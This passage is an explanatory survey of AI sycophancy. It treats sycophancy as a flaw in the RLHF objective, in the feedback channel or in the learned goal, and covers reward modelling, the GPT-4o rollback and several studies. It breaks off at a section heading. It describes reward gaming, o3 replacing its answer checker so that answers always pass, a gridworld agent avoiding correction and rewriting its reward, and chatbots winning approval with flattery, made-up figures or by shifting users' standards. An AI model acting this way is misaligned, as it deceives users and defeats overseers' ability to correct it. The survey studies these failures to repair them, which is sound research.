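# Sycophancy and influence on human raters: a flaw in the objective, the feedback channel or the learned goal?

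## Human judgment as reward and the three places a failure can lie

In AI research, sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted. A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's false claim or calls a mediocre poem brilliant. The behavior drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI began withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

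Developers train chatbots partly by having people judge a model's replies and adjusting the model to get better ratings. People sometimes prefer a pleasing reply to a correct one, and training passes that preference on to the model. Researchers have explained this failure in three ways, each of which implies repairing a different part of the system. Some blame the objective because they think the developers rewarded the wrong thing. Others think the model corrupts the channel through which people's feedback arrives. A third group thinks the model has learned to pursue approval, a goal the developers never intended.

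### From ratings to reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. No formula exists for a good answer to a question about a marriage or a business, so RLHF bases the reward on people's judgments. A *rater* is any person whose judgment of a model's output ends up as training reward, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

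*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the policy toward replies that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, RLHF's role in this process is largely to teach style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters can most easily mistake a pleasing answer for a good one when they judge these qualities.

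A reward model stands in for human raters because reinforcement learning needs far more scored attempts than a person could supply, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Their case for the method assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption does not cover a rater who cannot tell a sound business plan from a doomed one.

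Raters often work by comparison. Given replies A and B to the same prompt, a rater picks one. The standard way to turn picks into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of preferring A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A gap of 0 predicts that A wins 50% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores $r$ that make the raters' picks as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons, so a reply that wins by being right and one that wins by being charming get the same score if they win equally often against the same rivals.

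The policy then trains to maximize a quantity that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give as the standard RLHF objective:

$$\text{average } r \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift.

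Ratings can also be reactions to a single reply rather than comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team at Meta assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts from live users. The team then trained policies on a weighted mix of helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The policy with the heaviest weighting on hearts received 28% more hearts from users than the baseline model, while its helpfulness score, a prediction of annotators' preferences, fell by 16%.

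The heavily weighted model also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye on every turn. The reward model predicted hearts, which is what its makers had built it to do, but it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

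A policy trained in this way is rewarded by a fixed model that predicts how past raters would judge its outputs, so nothing it writes can change anyone's mind until developers show its outputs to people and collect new ratings. Leike and colleagues considered a tighter feedback loop, in which a user gives feedback while the policy trains. A company that retrains on clicks from users of its last version creates the same loop, but a slower one.

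### Flattery, deception and persuasion

"Sycophancy" has a narrower meaning in everyday use than in AI research. Dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe it as insincere praise of the powerful, usually for gain. AI researchers mostly leave motive out of the definition. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, because researchers cannot observe intent in most experiments. A model can therefore be called sycophantic whether or not it is trying to please anyone.

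Of 106 experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviors qualify. Most counted deference to a user's opinions, even when it came through selective framing. When the behavior concerned the user as a person, they reliably counted open flattery and unwarranted praise but did not reliably count softened criticism. The definition a benchmark uses affects its results. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice.

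*Rater influence* is distinct from sycophancy. It is any effect of a model's behavior on what a rater believes, feels or values that changes the rater's feedback. A clear proof that persuades a skeptical rater is an unobjectionable example. A chatbot that echoes a user's politics in a conversation never used for training is sycophantic, but it doesn't influence a rater.

Several acts can raise a rating without improving the answer. Flattery appeals to feelings by praising a person or a piece of work more than it deserves. Deception plants a false belief. Persuasion gives someone reasons, good or bad, to change a view or a standard, and it need not include any false statements. A single reply may do all three, but their effects can differ when tested separately. In an experiment by Rathje and colleagues that Ye and colleagues summarize, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot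 and think well of it, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. Some authors classify sycophancy as deception because it may leave users with false beliefs. That classification fits a chatbot that endorses a user's error, but it fits less well when a user enjoys a compliment and discounts it. Most studies of sycophancy also do not measure what users come to believe.

### Objective, channel and goal

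An *objective failure* occurs when the feedback or reward function works as built but rewards behavior the designers do not want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The game counted every point correctly, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Researchers also call this specification gaming, which Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning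 Models*, define as an action that developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation function. Their definition also covers a program that breaks into its own scoring system, which is not an objective failure in the sense used here because the scoring system is no longer working as built.

A *channel failure*, also called reward tampering, occurs when the system interferes with the process that produces the reward. Leike and colleagues illustrate it with Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. In 2018 they thought such examples somewhat contrived, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a real one in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). During a programming-contest task, OpenAI's o3 model replaced the function that checks answers with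 one that always reported success. The scores were used for testing, not training, so the case shows tampering but not its effect on a model's development. A better scoring rule would have stopped the boat from circling, but it would not have helped with o3, because o3 had prevented the rule from running.

A *goal failure* occurs when training leaves the model pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, and it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as well as before. The reward had been correct and the agent had not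 interfered with it. But "get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent learned the one that seems to be easier. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure, and its title is also the term for this strict form of goal failure, in which the training feedback was correct but fitted more than one goal.

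Much of the literature does not clearly separate these terms. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization as synonyms or near relatives of "reward hacking". They do rank the behavior on a scale according to what it exploits. They group sycophancy with wordiness, as surface features that happen to score well, and place manipulation of a judge higher and tampering with tests or logs at the top.

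### What changes when the rater is a person

In the boat example, the purpose of the race was in the designers' heads, the score was in the game's code, and the boat could alter neither. Human raters combine several of these roles. Their preferences are much of what developers have to define a good answer, and they also judge whether each reply is one. To judge a reply they have to read it, and reading it can change them.

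Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that was pleasant and wrong. The flaw may be in the objective, if the user's taste was the specification and the specification was bad. It may equally be in the feedback channel, if the user had a good standard but the reply distorted the rating. A model rewarded with thousands of such ratings may have learned to meet a poor standard of helpfulness or to please whoever is grading. These two goals could look the same on the training data, just as seeking the coin and seeking the right-hand wall look the same when the coin is always at that wall.

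Leike and colleagues include the feedback given to a reward model among the things an agent might interfere with, along with the reward model's code and the machine register that holds the reward. Code has a known correct state, so an engineer can check whether something has altered it. Interference with a person's judgment is harder to identify, because people change their minds frequently, often because they have learned something.

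Sources also differ on whose standard counts. Han and colleagues treat user satisfaction as the real aim and paid annotators as an imperfect stand-in. OpenAI drew nearly the opposite lesson from GPT-4o, which it had trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that the company was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

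### A business plan with a fatal flaw

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a user asks a chatbot to assess a business plan. The plan is fatally flawed because each unit costs more to deliver than any customer will pay. The chatbot might answer in four ways. Approval is the probability that the user gives a thumbs-up, and value is how good the designers would judge the reply on a scale from −1 to +1.

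| Reply | What it does | Approval | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the flaw | 0.4 | +1 |
| 2 | Praises the plan | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Backs the plan with made-up sales figures | 0.8 | −1 |
| 4 | Over several turns, talks the user into judging plans by their boldness | 0.75 | −1 |

Suppose the chatbot starts out naming the flaw 70% of the time and giving each of the other three replies 10% of the time, with approval as the reward and $\beta$ at 0.1. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{\text{approval}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Naming the flaw drops from 70% to 6%, while praise rises to 17%, the reply with made-up figures to 48% and the reply about boldness to 29%. Average approval rises from about 0.5 to 0.74, and average value falls from +0.45 to −0.79. A larger $\beta$ penalizes drift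 from the starting policy more heavily, so the shift is smaller. With $\beta$ at 1, the honest reply falls only to 62%. But no positive value of $\beta$ makes it more common than it was at the start, because it has the lowest approval of the four.

The three winning replies gain approval in different ways. Praise can work without changing the user's factual beliefs or standards, because people like compliments. The made-up figures leave the user's standards alone but give the user false evidence to judge by. The talk of boldness changes how the user judges plans. It need not include any false statements, and the thumbs-up that follows is sincere. We can't tell from the approval scores whether these are one kind of failure or several, or whether a chatbot that has learned to give such replies has the thumbs-up as its goal.

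## The case that sycophancy is a flaw in the specified objective

The simplest explanation of sycophancy treats it as the same kind of failure as the boat race. Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference, and training makes the policy better at earning the reward. The scoring system works as built, and the explanation does not assume that the model has a hidden goal of winning approval. Wang and colleagues take this view, describing a reward score as a compression of many qualities, such as truthfulness and tone, into one number. The score still reflects agreement because agreement often accompanies high ratings, and a policy can produce agreement more easily than better reasoning. If they are right, developers who want a less sycophantic model have to change what they reward.

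### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

The view rests on a distinction that Leike and colleagues drew in 2018 between *reward gaming*, a failure of the objective, and *reward tampering*, a failure of the feedback channel. They call both "reward hacking", but the remedies differ. Developers can in principle fix reward gaming by improving the reward model, although Leike and colleagues thought that doing so in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. Developers may have to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback to prevent tampering.

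Ibarz and colleagues showed gaming in Atari games by training a reward model on feedback, freezing it, and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's estimated reward kept rising while its real game score plummeted. Fresh feedback during training would have let people notice the exploit and correct it.

Flattery is harder to correct in this way. The Atari reward model had badly misjudged how well the agent was playing, but a reward model that scores flattery highly may have predicted its raters perfectly. More ratings from the same people would only make it more accurate about their taste for flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore call sycophancy a feature of the raters' preferences rather than a failure of reward modeling. They reserve the term "specification failure" for rewards meant to track correctness directly, such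 as software tests. But somebody chose to use raters' preferences as the reward, which produced behavior the designers did not want, so this is still an objective failure in the broader sense.

### How a tilted reward increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and they sort the possible replies into those that endorse the falsehood and those that do not. Let $p$ be the share of endorsing replies before reward training. As in the business-plan example, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. It is convenient to write $\eta = 1/\beta$ and call it the optimization strength, since a lighter penalty on drift lets training push harder toward high rewards. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter $\beta$ for this inverse.)

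Let $A$ be 1 for a reply that agrees with the falsehood and 0 for one that corrects it. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1 + \eta r$, and substituting this into the reweighted average gives

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = \eta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The covariance is over the replies the model gave before reward training, and it is positive when agreeing replies tend to have above-average reward. For a yes-or-no trait, it reduces to the expression on the right, where $\Delta$ is the mean reward of agreeing replies minus the mean reward of correcting ones.

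Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time, agreeing replies score 0.5 higher on average, and the optimization strength is 2. The formula gives a change of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, so agreement rises to 64%. A strength of 2 is not especially small, but in this case the approximation holds up. If all agreeing replies have one reward and all correcting replies another, the exact result is

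$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{\eta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\eta\Delta} + (1-p)}$$

which comes to 64.4%. Doubling the strength to 4 raises agreement to 83%, where the approximation would have predicted 88%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ matters as much as the gap. A model that endorses the falsehood only 1% of the time goes to 2.7% under the same reward and strength. Training on a reward that favors the falsehood therefore increases false endorsements most on questions where the model already gave mixed answers, and very little where it almost always answered correctly.

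A developer who checks only average rewards can miss that strong optimization will increase agreement. Agreement rises exactly when the average of $e^{\eta r}$ is higher among agreeing replies than among correcting ones, and a few replies with exceptionally high rewards can dominate that average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.5, nine in ten agreeing replies get 0, and the tenth is charming enough to get 3. Agreeing replies then have a lower average reward, 0.3. With an optimization strength $\eta$ of 0.1, agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 39.6%. With a strength of 2, it rises to 91%, and nearly all the agreeing replies are the charming kind.

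### From biased choices to a gap in reward

The gap $\Delta$ comes from the raters, because fitting a reward model means using the Bradley–Terry formula in reverse to infer scores from their choices. If raters choose the agreeing reply over the correction with probability $P$, the fitted scores differ by $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. The gap of 0.5 in the worked case means that raters choose agreement only 62% of the time, yet this is enough to turn a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually doesn't.

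Collecting more ratings does not remove a consistent bias toward agreement. Random errors cancel out as ratings accumulate, but a million ratings from people who choose agreement 62% of the time only give a more precise estimate of that 62%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about raters under stress. If stress regularly shifts judgments in one direction, averaging does not remove the shift, even when the raters work independently. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and has no data on how often it happens.

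Shapira and colleagues show that, with many pairs of replies, the gap equals the average of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$ over all pairings of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, provided that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. This average can favor the kind of reply that wins less often. Suppose ten agreeing replies are each compared with one correction. Nine beat it 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but the average is slightly below zero, so the learned reward favors the correction.

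The bias is also toward whatever the user believes, not toward one side of an issue. Raters could reward agreement both with a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and with one who thinks it is a triumph. A dataset with equal numbers of both users would look balanced but still train a reward model to favor agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might lean this way. A rater may find the agreeing reply kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception and pick the reply that matches it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as with thumbs-up buttons. This is their conjecture, which they did not test.

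They did test the other steps. They turned factual questions into prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The replies endorsing the error had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used best-of-N sampling, which selects the reply with the highest reward-model score out of N. On the prompts where endorsing the error had scored higher, increasing N made sycophantic replies more likely to be selected, and on the other prompts it made them less likely. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

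These results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the claim that rewards generally favor flattery, since the reward models favored the correction on most prompts. The prompts were also questions with known answers, and factual errors are easier to penalize than excessive praise of a poem. The tilt toward sycophancy may therefore be larger for praise, but the experiment did not measure this.

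Shapira and colleagues also derive a repair. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all those that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model did. There is exactly one, and developers could reach it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every reply that endorses a falsehood:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

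Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\eta r}$ among agreeing and correcting replies. In the worked case, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 40%. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty shared by all prompts with a false premise.

The penalty is a theoretical result. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but does not remove what was already there. It also requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when a reply endorses a view through selective framing. It applies only to prompts with a false premise, and identifying those prompts requires the same knowledge that the raters may have lacked.

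### What preference data reward

This mechanism works only if human ratings favor sycophantic replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first detailed search for such a bias. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from the labels. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more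 than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

Next they examined the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot released in 2023. They wrote down 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if the correction explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because a related reward model had selected the sycophantic replies as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts. The percentages therefore describe very persuasive falsehoods, not typical chatbot answers.

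Sharma and colleagues then gave the same pairs to crowdworkers to find out whether the fault lay in the reward model or in human judgment. If people had reliably preferred the truth, more ratings would have fixed the reward model. The workers tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who held the false belief, and none could look anything up, so their errors came from being unable to tell a good argument from a bad one, not from enjoying personal praise.

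A further comparison shows that part of the fault was in what the reward model was set up to score. Sharma and colleagues prefaced each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this addition, the same reward model picked less sycophantic replies. It could evidently distinguish more truthful replies to some extent, but its ordinary scores gave truthfulness too little weight.

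Later work suggests that human ratings favor sycophancy less strongly and less consistently than the early results implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. At Meta, they used a language model to grade how far each reply in three preference datasets went along with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The figures below give the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

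| Dataset | Who did the rating | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues analyzed, the preference for agreeable replies was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena showed the opposite pattern, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred replies that resisted an invalid moral claim. Cheng and colleagues, who created the ELEPHANT benchmark, also found only small differences between preferred and rejected replies in four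 datasets.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple account in which raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. A modified version of the objective view can still hold. A reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to score agreement highly, which is appropriate for those claims, and then do the same for false ones. A small preference for agreement can also have a large effect. In HH-RLHF the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the comparisons that were not ties. If raters favored agreement with a false claim that strongly, an optimization strength of 2 would raise agreement from 40% to 57%. Whether they do depends heavily on who is rating and what they are rating, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the human preferences.

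The clearest demonstration that a specification can produce sycophancy comes from researchers who trained models using an automated judge with written instructions, so there was no human rater to influence. They began with values that people generally endorse, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus turn each into a grading rubric. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that favored the value and another with a rubric that favored its opposite.

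After 1,000 training steps, the models whose rubrics favored the values agreed wrongly with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference grew during training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500, and by the end the rate was higher for all 20 values. Three points is a modest effect, and the team had deliberately searched for values likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

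### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn April update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic after its reward was changed. OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The update combined a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with better use of memory, fresher data and other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

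OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A/B tests of this kind count thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they relied on much the same evidence as the new reward and shared its weakness if users' approval was a poor guide to quality.

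The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

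Both explanations describe a flaw in the objective. The thumbs-up button recorded what users thought of each reply, the training used those records as intended, and OpenAI had given the wrong things too much weight. But OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up signal. It called its diagnosis an early assessment, said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and noted that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

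### Sycophancy before reward training

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models were sycophantic even before they had trained on a biased reward, which should not happen if such a reward causes sycophancy. In their tests, a user gave a self-description, such as holding a particular view about research on language, and then asked a question related to it. Large models tended to give the answer that suited the user. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference to this tendency, while model size mattered much more.

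The finding did not hold for OpenAI's models. On the questions about language research, the answers of three OpenAI base models, which had learned only to predict text, matched the user's view between 48% and 57% of the time, where 50% is chance. The answers of two later models trained on human ratings matched it more than 90% of the time. The results may differ because Anthropic's model with no reinforcement learning was possibly not a base model in the usual sense, and had already been trained to imitate a polite and helpful assistant.

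*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps settle the dispute by separating two behaviors. It covers 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from the base model to the final release. All the base models deferred to a claim in the prompt. But dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every version that had gone through later training. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of those later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

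The first kind of deference must come from something other than reward. Text written by people contains a lot of agreement, and a claim in a prompt is often good evidence about what follows. Caving to an objection fits the objective view better, but later training usually includes imitation of example conversations as well as reward, and a model could learn to cave from the examples.

Defenders of the objective view can accept all of this, because their claim is about what reward training does to an existing tendency. The mechanism worked out by Shapira and colleagues takes the starting level of agreement as given. A model that never agreed with false claims would have $p = 0$, and no reward, however large, could increase its agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which they attributed in part to earlier stages of training.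 Two forms of sycophancy then grew during reinforcement learning: tailoring feedback to what the user liked, and repeating a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward which strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out, and this did not happen.

This reply covers both a reward that favors agreement and one that is indifferent to it, but indifference is the less serious flaw. If the gap is zero, training leaves agreement where it was, so the developers have failed to remove a fault that their reward did not produce. The evidence from Claude 2 is mixed on which kind of reward it had. When Sharma and colleagues applied its reward model to an earlier Claude model through best-of-N sampling, repetition of users' mistakes went down, whereas it went up during reinforcement learning.

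Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, dispute a different part of the view, that better rewards would be enough. In their theory, a model acts on a simplified picture of what earns reward, and that picture may not distinguish approval from accuracy. A sycophantic model then receives only feedback that is consistent with the picture, so it stays sycophantic. Biased feedback is part of their explanation too, but they think developers must also change the model's internal assumptions. Shapira and colleagues derive rising sycophancy without assuming that the model has any picture of its raters. Their result does not rule out such a picture, but it means that an increase in agreement during reward training is not by itself evidence that the model has one.

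## The case that influencing raters corrupts the feedback channel

The objective view treats raters' preferences as fixed, but a chatbot's replies can change the people who rate them. In the business-plan example, the user came to judge plans by their boldness. If the developers had asked that user what makes a plan good, the answer would have been as sincere as the thumbs-up, but it would have reflected a standard the user got from the chatbot.

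On the channel view, a rater is a measuring instrument inside the world that the system acts on. Holding a match to a thermostat's thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, and choosing a better target temperature does not help. A chatbot that wins higher ratings by changing what raters believe or value interferes with the instrument in the same way. The objective view's remedy is to reward something closer to what people want. But developers usually find out what people want by asking them, and after such interference those answers are unreliable too.

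Some influence on raters is harmless or even useful, like calibrating an instrument. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Booth (2025) used training and interface design to make people's expressed preferences better fit the formula a learning algorithm assumes, while aiming to leave the underlying preferences unchanged. Every type of intervention had a significant effect for at least one such formula. The channel view therefore needs a way to distinguish interference from calibration and from ordinary learning.

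### Observed and intended reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a formal definition. They write the reward as a function $R$ with an adjustable setting $\Theta$, which represents the standard by which the function scores. At each time step $t$, the agent receives the *observed reward*, while the designers care about the *intended reward*:

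$$\text{observed: } R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{intended: } R(S_t;\Theta_*)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ is the standard in use at that time, and $\Theta_*$ is the standard the designers intend. In the boat race, the two standards differed from the start and the boat could change neither, so the failure lay in the objective. In tampering, the agent's actions make the standards diverge or prevent people from bringing them together.

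Designers often cannot write $\Theta_*$ down, so they assume that the standard in use will match it, at least eventually, as long as certain conditions hold. Everitt and colleagues call these the *intended-RF conditions* (RF for reward function). Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the function's code alone and does not tamper with the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

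This definition covers direct interference with the reward, as when rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center kept pressing a button and forgot to eat and sleep. It also covers feedback tampering, which means influencing the human feedback used to learn or update a reward function. In one hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which makes its reward permanently maximal.

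A reward function can also fail because it receives false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The reward function still rewards reaching the destination, but its input is now false. They call this *input tampering* and describe it with a second setting, $\Theta^O$, for the relationship between the facts that matter to the task and what the reward function observes. Some variation in that relationship is normal, since a robot that turns its head sees something different. Tampering pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended, for example by putting a picture in front of the camera.

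If we treat the user as the reward function, each misleading reply in the business-plan example takes a different one of the two forms. The made-up sales figures falsify the function's inputs, and the talk of boldness changes the function itself. Plain praise does neither, because it doesn't change what the user knows about the plan or how much they enjoy compliments.

The honest reply changes the user's beliefs more than praise does, because it reveals the flaw. The reply is not tampering, because someone who asks for an assessment expects to learn from it, and the developers want ratings from people who know the facts.

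The two forms of tampering are harder to separate when developers train a reward model on the user's ratings. If a user gives a reply a thumbs-up because they believe its false figures, that rating becomes training data, and the reward model may learn to score false figures highly. A single reply can therefore both falsify the user's inputs and corrupt the feedback that trains the reward function.

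### An agent that changes its own standard

Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for $\Theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and −1 for $\Theta_{\text{rock}}$. By mistake, the agent starts with a reward function that rewards rocks instead. A user on one of the squares will correct both values if the agent passes through that square. Each value also has its own square, and stepping on it switches the value between −1 and +1. The intended-RF conditions require that the agent not walk around the user or step on the squares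 that hold the values.

An agent that maximizes observed reward breaks these conditions. It sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. If it gets one diamond and two rocks into the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 at every time step, while the intended reward is −1. An agent that visited the user and brought only the diamond would observe 1, which is also the intended reward. An agent that kept the mistaken standard and brought only the two rocks would observe 2. The agent therefore observes more reward by avoiding correction than by accepting it, and the most by rewriting the standard.

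This worked example has a known best policy, so it shows which actions maximize reward, not how often real systems tamper. The agent needs no concept of deception, since it is only finding the actions that lead to the most reward. Those actions count as tampering because the designers interpret certain squares as a user and a reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that tampering could not be identified from a standard mathematical description with only states, actions and rewards.

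### When a system gains by influencing a rater

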